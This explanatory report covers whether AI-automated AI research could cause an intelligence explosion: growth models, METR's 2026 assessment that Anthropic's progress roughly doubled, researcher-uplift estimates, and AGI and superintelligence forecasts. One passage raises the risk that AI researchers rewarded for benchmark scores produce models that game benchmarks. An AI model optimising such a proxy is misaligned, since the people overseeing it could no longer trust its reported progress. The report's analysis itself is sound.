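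If σ is above 1, enough AI researchers can make up for a lack of computing power, perhaps by designing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. In the long run, α stops mattering, and λ > β is enough for an explosion. If σ is below 1, research input has a limit that adding labour cannot raise. Growth would then keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

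Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, and they estimated σ from how strongly the companies responded. When they counted raw computing power, the estimate was 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace computing power. They then counted the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model. Such experiments have become more expensive as models have grown, and the estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

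Neither estimate deserves much weight. Both rest on 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu lacked yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training. That assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, even though the pessimistic estimate depends on this number. The ratio is also in doubt, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

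How companies behave may be a better guide. If labour and computing power were strict complements, companies would spend a shrinking share of their budgets on chips as chips got cheaper. A reader commenting on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, pointed out that this share has not shrunk. Davidson found this persuasive against a bottleneck in raw computing power, but less persuasive against a bottleneck in near-frontier experiments. Epoch AI, which Forethought quotes for the opposing view, expects some complementarity because it is common elsewhere in the economy.

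Even if there is a limit to how much AI researchers can speed up software progress, it might be high. On one assumption in Davidson's essay, an unlimited supply of them would speed it up about 30-fold and no further. What now takes a year would then take about 12 days, although this would not be an explosion in the mathematical sense.

Another objection is that some algorithms help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for large training runs than for small ones. If so, AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips could invent excellent algorithms but be unable to use them fully. Researchers may also have found algorithms of this kind because they expected more chips every year, and might find other kinds if the supply stopped growing, though nobody has tested this.

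Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to track the loop without knowing how labour and computing power combine. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a model gains about 6.5 points when effective compute grows 2.7-fold. If returns to total research input are about 1, the loop sustains itself when each extra point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. They roughly estimate 9% for recent years, based on Anthropic employees' own reports of how much AI helps them, which are probably too high. So the loop was probably below the threshold on average over that period, though each point's effect seems to be growing.

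### Time and physical limits

Experiments take time as well as chips, and thinking faster does not make a factory run faster. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985 that shows why this matters. Suppose AI researchers need two years to double the speed of chips. Running on the new chips, they work twice as fast and need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three, and after four years their speed is infinite. This result depends on experiments and factories speeding up as much as the researchers do.

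Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this problem is general. Growth can become infinite by a fixed date only if the time for one trip round the feedback loop shrinks towards zero. If every trip takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of trips can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Most earlier models leave out this limit because they treat improvement as continuous.

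A minimum time per round rules out infinite growth, but growth could still look explosive to anyone living through it. If each round takes three months and makes software twice as good, software improves 16-fold in a year. If each round makes it ten times as good, it improves 10,000-fold. Ord regards growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite as the default outcome when a loop gives increasing returns.

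Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, adds that only so much research can be done in parallel. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, make and test one change before they can build on it. AI researchers would be easier to coordinate than people, since they can share their notes and begin with identical knowledge. But copies of one model also tend to have the same ideas. Trammell still expects automated research to cause a technological explosion, but he thinks its timing depends on how quickly methods for dividing up the work improve, which hardly anyone has measured.

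Work that AI cannot do also limits the loop. If people still do a tenth of the research at their old pace, and the rest has to wait for it, the whole process can speed up at most tenfold. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. Whether it will is uncertain, and the evidence on judging research is mixed. Newer models did no better than older ones at choosing between AI safety proposals. But Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison of research decisions in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

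Finally, software can improve only so far. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, better code can at most make it twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves whatever is easiest to optimise, then progress slows when something else becomes the constraint. But some kinds of progress have gone on for a long time. By their figures, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, by a factor of 700 in seven years. People also learn language from far fewer words than any language model, so more efficient learning is possible.

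In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) combined guesses about the initial speed-up from automation, the returns to research and the distance to these limits. They estimated about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. The inputs are largely judgement, so the percentages are best read as informed opinion. Still, the estimates suggest that people who take the explosion seriously expect it to be limited in size.

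### From more researchers to superintelligence

In the equations, a higher S means more AI researchers. Twenty million competent researchers are not a superintelligence, and Ord notes that models of this kind describe a "labour explosion". To reach superintelligence, the researchers must also make each system more capable. Efficiency helps with this, because if training needs a tenth of the computing power, a company can use what it saves to train a much stronger model. It is unknown how the benefit of better researchers compares with the benefit of more researchers. If no number of average researchers can replace one outstanding scientist, gains in ability would speed up the loop more than the equations imply.

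The AI Futures Project builds its model around this possibility. It expects coding to matter less and less once it is fully automated, because experiments become the constraint. The main driver of progress is then research taste, which is skill at choosing a direction, selecting experiments and interpreting results. Better taste gets more progress out of each experiment, so it partly makes up for scarce chips. In the model's fastest simulations, taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and these improvements alone keep progress accelerating.

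AI could become superhuman at AI research without becoming superhuman at everything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. The feedback loop requires only the narrow kind. AI can test an algorithm in minutes, but learning which drugs work or how to run a hospital takes real-world data, which better algorithms don't make arrive any faster. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration limited to easily checked work is more likely in the near term than a general one. It could become general if the AI researchers discovered how to learn a new field from very little data.

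### What a slow transition would look like

In a slow transition, AI would take over most AI research, and progress would speed up for a while, perhaps several-fold. Then, as ideas got harder to find and experiments had to wait for chips, progress would depend increasingly on new hardware. Superintelligence would arrive over many years through a series of models, each requiring larger data centres than the last. AI might surpass everyone in mathematics and programming long before it did so in biology or management. Politics could slow progress further. Local opposition helped to stop at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

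Even this transition might be fast by ordinary standards, because growth in computing power and the feedback loop reinforce each other. With λ/β = 1.2 and α = 0.4, as before, the software loop cannot accelerate on its own. Suppose a company doubles its computing power every year. If people do the research and their number also doubles every year, software doubles 1.2 times a year. If AI does the research, each software gain also enlarges the AI workforce, and the pace settles at about 4.3 doublings a year, a 20-fold improvement each year. Progress would fade only if the supply of chips stopped growing.

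In the AI Futures Project's simulations, superintelligence sometimes arrives a few months after a superhuman AI researcher, while in other runs the feedback loop in AI research stalls until more computing power is available. Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, estimated in December 2025 that superintelligence had a 30% chance of arriving within a year of an automated coder, an earlier milestone, and a 60% chance of arriving within three years of it.

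## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI companies now use their own models for much of the work of building the next ones. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and engineering work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. These figures measure how much of the work AI does, but not how much faster the models improve as a result. Even if AI wrote all of a company's code, progress could still be limited by how quickly the company finds new ideas.

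The best evidence on speed is an outside assessment of Anthropic that METR published on 5 November 2026. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that they saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models themselves.

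Most of the team judged that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks at roughly double their earlier pace, meaning the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and a result that someone can grade. METR was highly uncertain and said that a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions, for example about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

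The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, including unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. It also makes it hard to defend the view that the pace was unchanged apart from a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, which someone could argue from public models alone. However, Anthropic may have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make the later speed-up look larger than it was.

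Benchmark saturation adds to the uncertainty, because the best models now get nearly everything right on many tests. On an S-shaped curve like the one behind the index, a rise from 97% to 98.5% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 67%. On a 200-question test, the first rise takes only three more correct answers, while the second takes 34. Luck or a few faulty questions can therefore shift the estimate considerably in either direction.

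METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and that other factors had played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made research about 1.8 times as fast. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

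AI progress has sped up before for a different reason. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability began to rise faster in 2024, apparently when the first reasoning models arrived. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and they succeeded largely because people had devised a new way to train them. So a faster trend alone does not prove that AI is doing the research, and the case for that depends on what METR learned inside the company.

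### What readers cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said rival developers could use these confidential details to speed up their own work.

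Readers can therefore examine the benchmark estimate but not METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot check this finding either. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

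Publishing everything might not settle the matter, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine them. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR reached a conclusion about it. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR disclosed all of this, and also that companies might deny it access in future if it criticised redactions.

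Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In August, the public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, and that the company was less sure than before because its tests were saturating (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate of just under two times. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and said that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

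The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that the company crosses when capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic has since said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

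METR's doubling does not quite settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. The policy compares current progress with the fastest earlier rate, while METR used the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic was unusually slow in those months, it could double that pace and still fall short.

### How much faster researchers must be working

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. This is the argument of Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence. Her estimate of the labour uplift, meaning how many times faster researchers work because they use AI, has three steps:

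1. Models improve through better algorithms and through larger training runs, and only the algorithms have sped up. If each used to supply half of the progress, algorithmic progress must triple for the total to double, since 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra assumes that it rose two- to threefold.
2. Finding better algorithms takes computing power for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much labour.
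3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. The uplift then has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace, and after several months of this it might need to be about tenfold.

A tenfold uplift here means that AI helps as much as if every researcher could do ten days of thinking, talking and typing in one day. That is more useful than turning each researcher into a team of ten, because people on a team get in each other's way and have to wait for one another.

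Cotra acknowledges that the result is very sensitive to the inputs. The table repeats her first two steps for other speed-ups and for the values of α discussed earlier, where α is how much research depends on computing power. It assumes that algorithms used to supply half of all progress and that AI caused the whole acceleration.

| Speed-up in overall progress | Labour uplift if α = 0.4 | If α = 0.5 | If α = 2/3 |
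|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 1.4 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 9 | 27 |
| 3 | 15 | 25 | 125 |

METR would not have been surprised by a 1.3-fold or a threefold speed-up, so its assessment is compatible with an uplift of anywhere from about twofold to more than a hundredfold. An uplift as large as 125-fold is hard to believe. If it is wrong, then a threefold speed-up is unlikely, the weight on computing power should be less than two-thirds, or much of the acceleration had other causes.

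### Staff surveys and lines of code

In October, Anthropic's employees estimated that the company's best internal model sped up their work about twelvefold on average, which is close to Cotra's estimate. The figure comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and Brinsa notes that METR treated it as very loose evidence.

There are good reasons to be cautious about employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, noting that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Around the same time, Anthropic's employees were reporting a fourfold uplift. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be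 equally happy to give up AI altogether if its technical staff could instead do everything, including meetings, four times as fast. Its author, Ryan Greenblatt, thought this very unlikely.

People can even be wrong about whether AI helps them. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI and others without. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20%. Today's tools are far stronger, so the trial can't be used to estimate the current speedup, but it shows how wrong self-reports can be. METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 but later judged the results too unreliable to use (*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026). No controlled experiment has yet measured how much the models of late 2026 help researchers.

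In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), in an analysis for METR that reflects his own opinion, worked out what this increase might mean for research.

Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code, and research output is proportional to the square root of code multiplied by the square root of everything else. Eight times as much code then gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research, even if AI helps only with code. The uplift stays between 2.7 and 3 if code and other work are harder or easier to substitute for each other. If they are hard to substitute, AI must have made coding about 23 times faster, and researchers now spend only 17% of their time on it. If they are easy to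 substitute, coding is only about five times faster, and researchers spend 83% of their time on it.

A more serious problem is that a line of code may be less useful than it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, developers with AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. The middle of that range would reduce Kwa's estimate to about 2.1. When code is easy to produce, people are also tempted to build things they would never have written by hand, such as elaborate charts that nobody needs. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush disagreed with him and suggested that there might be only about 2.5 times as much useful code, which would put the uplift near 1.6, compared with Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5.

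Kwa's and Cotra's numbers conflict less than they seem to, because Kwa used data from the spring and counted only AI's help with code, while Cotra was writing about October and all kinds of work. But to close the gap, better models would have had to raise the uplift about fourfold in half a year, which seems like a lot. A threefold to sixfold uplift would fit most of this evidence if overall progress sped up by somewhat less than a factor of two. Cotra's tenfold estimate is close to the employees' twelvefold one, but this adds little support for a higher number, since Cotra's estimate depends on uncertain assumptions and the employees' estimate is based on emoji.

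### From faster researchers to automated research

People still direct the work, however large these gains may be. METR reported that AI working entirely on its own cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, but researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" suggesting that it could soon. At OpenAI, GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

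In September, two months before METR's assessment, Chan and colleagues argued that governments should prepare for AI to take over the rest. Their paper carries unusual weight because its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. Some tentative extrapolations put the automation of months-long research projects at mid-2028, but Chan and colleagues do not predict full automation by then. They write only that full automation within the next few years "should be taken seriously".

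Some individuals go further. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) gave at least a 60% chance that AI research with no human involvement would happen by the end of 2028. Clark co-founded Anthropic and is one of Chan's co-authors. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt put the chance of full automation by the same date at a bit below 30%, about twice his previous estimate.

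In a November reply to Chan's paper, Hattiangadi and colleagues objected that nobody can specify what automated AI research would have to deliver. This is a problem for anyone extrapolating from benchmarks. A coding task comes with a test that the program must pass, but there is no such test for "a more intelligent system". If a company rewards its AI researchers for raising benchmark scores, it may get models that are excellent at benchmarks and little better at anything else.

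But human researchers have no complete specification either, and they have still made AI much more capable. They use rough measures, notice when these stop being useful and replace them. So the objection is a weak reason to think AI can't speed up research, but a better reason to doubt that AI could soon do the research alone. Someone has to judge whether a higher score reflects a real improvement, and AI has a mixed record on such judgements.

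### Whether the feedback loop is running away

An intelligence explosion requires more than a one-time doubling. METR's assessment is good evidence that AI speeds up research. It is weaker evidence that the research makes AI better in general, because the assessment mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, and METR was unsure how far the gains extend to other work.

The public evidence shows very little about whether the gains outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The pace of progress alone can't show this, because in the growth equation from the previous section, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress takes the same ninefold labour uplift at a given moment, however quickly ideas are getting harder to find. If they are getting harder to find quickly, the company will later need more additional uplift to maintain that rate. Estimates of algorithmic progress over time would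 help, but Anthropic redacted them.

Chan and colleagues judged in September that productivity gains from AI had not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but that newer systems were probably approaching it. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this, which makes it harder to dismiss, but a bottleneck might become visible only when research reaches it. For example, training runs of three months or more barely slow progress while people need longer than that to prepare the next model, but they would slow it a great deal once preparation took less time than training.

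If Anthropic's pace stays at twice the old rate, it will make what used to be ten years of progress in five. If the pace keeps doubling every year, that will take a little over two years. There is only one year of data, and the estimate's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace is consistent with both scenarios.

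## When do forecasters expect AGI and superintelligence, and how well have they done?

METR reported on 5 November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Within two weeks, several well-known forecasters had brought forward their dates for superintelligence. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. The median expert on a large panel surveyed in the spring expected AGI around 2050.

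These forecasts concern different milestones, and the panel answered before the year's biggest surprises. The forecasters also use different methods. Some extend a measured trend, some survey experts or pool predictions on a website, and others simulate how AI research might speed itself up.

### Extending a trend

Suppose the best AI had a time horizon of 16 hours, at 50% success, in March 2026. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times as long, or about seven doublings. The horizon would reach a working year in early 2028 if it doubled every 105 days, or in spring 2030 if it doubled every seven months, as it did on average from 2019 to early 2025.

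The table shows how much the answer depends on the target and the required success rate. The last row starts from the 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes that METR measured for a preview of Claude Mythos in May 2026.

| Target | Doubling every 105 days | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month, 50% success | Early 2027 | Early 2028 |
| One working year, 50% success | Early 2028 | Spring 2030 |
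| Ten working years, 50% success | Early 2029 | Early 2032 |
| One working year, 80% success | Early 2029 | Late 2031 |

No horizon is known to correspond to AGI. METR's tasks are self-contained pieces of software work, so an AI with a one-year horizon might still be poor at deciding what to build, and we can infer little from its horizon about its skill at law or management. But a company can split a year-long project into week-long pieces, so a much shorter horizon might be enough to automate most of its coding. Lifland and colleagues wrote in August that it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds even to an automated coder, a narrower milestone than AGI.

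The doubling time may also change. Someone who can run a one-year project needs few new skills to run a two-year one, so later doublings could be easier than earlier ones. Starting from a doubling time of 105 days, the horizon reaches one year in September 2027 if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and in December 2028 if each takes 10% more. In the first case, infinitely many doublings would take only 1,050 days in total, so the horizon would become infinite in early 2029.

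### Panels and prediction platforms

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy researchers. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars. For the panel's eighth survey, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. It asked when more than half the panel would agree that such a system existed.

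The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Those years assume it happens before 2100, so an expert who held both median views would give only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The middle half of the experts' range runs from 2039 to 2065, so the panel as a whole is far from certain that AGI is distant.

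The panel's short-term forecasts are a reason to trust its long-term ones less. Experts expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, superforecasters by 2028 and the public by 2037. The Mythos result, published while the survey was still open, was only about 1.4 doublings short of eight hours. Even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, AI would reach eight hours in early 2027. The experts may have underestimated progress toward AGI just as much, though they could be wrong about coding and still be right that law and management will take much longer.

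Metaculus, a website where anyone can make and revise predictions, draws on a larger and less select group. By October 2026, before METR's assessment, its median forecast for a "weakly general" AI was September 2027. For a general AI, a harder milestone that includes robotics, it was November 2030, with a 50% chance of arrival between March 2028 and October 2036. On a separate question, forecasters expected the first superintelligence 28 months after weakly general AI.

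Adding 28 months to September 2027 gives January 2030, so Metaculus users apparently expect superintelligence ten months before general AI. Medians from different questions do not have to be consistent with each other, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. The robotics requirement may also explain part of the discrepancy, since an AI could surpass everyone at mental work before anyone builds a capable body for it.

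The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has also moved a lot. It was April 2030 in a copy from February 2025, and April 2033 a year later, according to a page stored by Longterm Wiki. By October 2026 it was back within seven months of April 2030.

### How the AI Futures Model works

A trend line usually assumes that progress continues at its recent pace. The AI Futures Model instead simulates what happens if AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Its main steps are:

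1. It projects how much computing power and how many researchers a leading AI company will have.
2. It estimates how much coding AI can do at each level of effective compute. Faster coding lets the company run more experiments, which yield better algorithms and therefore more effective compute.
3. Once AI has automated coding, the simulation concentrates on research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments.
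4. It repeats the calculation with many different combinations of assumptions, which gives a range of dates instead of a single one.

Each forecaster then adjusts the result for things the model leaves out. In January 2026, Lifland set his date for top-expert-dominating AI a year and a half earlier than the model's because the model doesn't account for how AI could help chip production and the wider economy.

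The hardest number to choose is the effective compute that an automated coder needs. The first version derived it from time horizons, which made the forecast very sensitive to whether each doubling gets easier than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that this assumption alone can move the automated coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative model, which does not distinguish between coding and taste, predicts near-total automation of AI research in about 2032.

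In August the AI Futures Project added two other ways of setting the number, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift (how many times faster engineers code with AI). The group prefers uplift and published a version of that method simple enough to work by hand. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

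If current uplift was 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in April, the date becomes September 2027. If it was 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study that METR thought was biased downward, the date becomes May 2029. Lifland and his co-authors were somewhat encouraged that all three methods gave similar dates, but each method relies on a judgement about what an automated coder requires.

### Revisions from April 2025 to November 2026

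*AI 2027* describes a takeoff to superintelligence during 2027. That was Kokotajlo's modal year, the single most likely one, but his median was already 2028. Many readers took the scenario as a central forecast, though Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested treating it as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. Newspapers later compared the old mode with new medians and so overstated the delay in the forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) corrected this mistake.

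The table gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI, which they define as top-expert-dominating AI. The April 2026 figures are approximate.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

During 2025 the dates moved later, partly because of corrections to the first model and partly because progress was slower than in the scenario. The December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one, in significant part because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

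In spring 2026 the forecast dates began moving earlier again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, cited faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone moves the date about six months earlier. By August his median for an automated coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030.

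The largest change came after METR's assessment. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI had sped up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4%. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

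They tried several calculations:

- Extending recent progress in research taste gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the share of research tasks that AI handles at Anthropic gives late 2027.
- Extending employees' reports of their own uplift gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 gives a median of February 2027. Requiring a speed-up of 1.2-fold in May as well gives later dates.

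Most of these calculations use data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The February date also comes from simulations that were very unlikely under the model. When actual events are that unlikely under a model, the model may be wrong, and the few simulations that match those events are then a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion.

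The November revision also depends heavily on one uncertain measurement. METR said that an overall speed-up of 1.3 would not be surprising. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, AI's effect is about 1.24-fold instead of 1.7-fold, which removes much of the reason for the revision.

### Other forecasts after METR's assessment

In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo in late November. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI researchers could make many years' worth of progress with a fixed stock of chips and little new data. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to justify high confidence, and his median estimate for full automation is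 2040.

Erdil is not predicting a slowdown, though. By the end of 2027, he expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that today's weaknesses, such as needing huge amounts of data, would disappear fairly quickly after that.

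In Patel's *We could be 12 months away* (2026), Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. He therefore thinks it will probably not arrive by November 2027, even without a slowdown.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted both conversations, changed his mind between August and November. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) he expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. He argues that AI research suits AI better than mathematics does, because companies need methods that work and care little about elegant theories. This is a fair point, but testing a training method at full scale costs far more than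 checking a proof.

Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters are moving in the right direction but some have gone too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under 50%". He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

| Milestone | Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, as the panel defines it | Panel experts | April–May 2026 | 80% before 2100; median 2050 if it happens |
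| AGI, as the panel defines it | Panel superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 80% before 2100; median 2047 if it happens |
| Eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | Panel's public sample | April–May 2026 | Median 2037 |
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus | By October 2026 | Median September 2027 |
| General AI, including robotics | Metaculus | By October 2026 | Median November 2030 |
| 99% automation of AI research | METR's simpler model | February 2026 | About 2032 |
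| Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Probably in 2027* |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Under 50% in 2027* |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028* |
| AI beyond any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | Erdil | November 2026 | About 20% before 2029 |
| AI beyond any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Above 50% before 2029 |
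| Full automation | Erdil | November 2026 | Median 2040 |
| Superintelligence | Christiano | November 2026 | About 33% within a year* |
| AI as good as the best experts in every field | Patel | November 2026 | By 2030 |

The forecasts marked with asterisks assume no deliberate slowdown, so a forecast of what will actually happen has to include the chance of one. If a forecaster gives top-expert-dominating AI a 50% chance without a slowdown, and sees a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, the overall chance is 0.7 × 50%, or 35%.

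### How earlier forecasts turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that most forecasters had underestimated progress, contrary to the usual complaint that they exaggerate. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. Experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, and the things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

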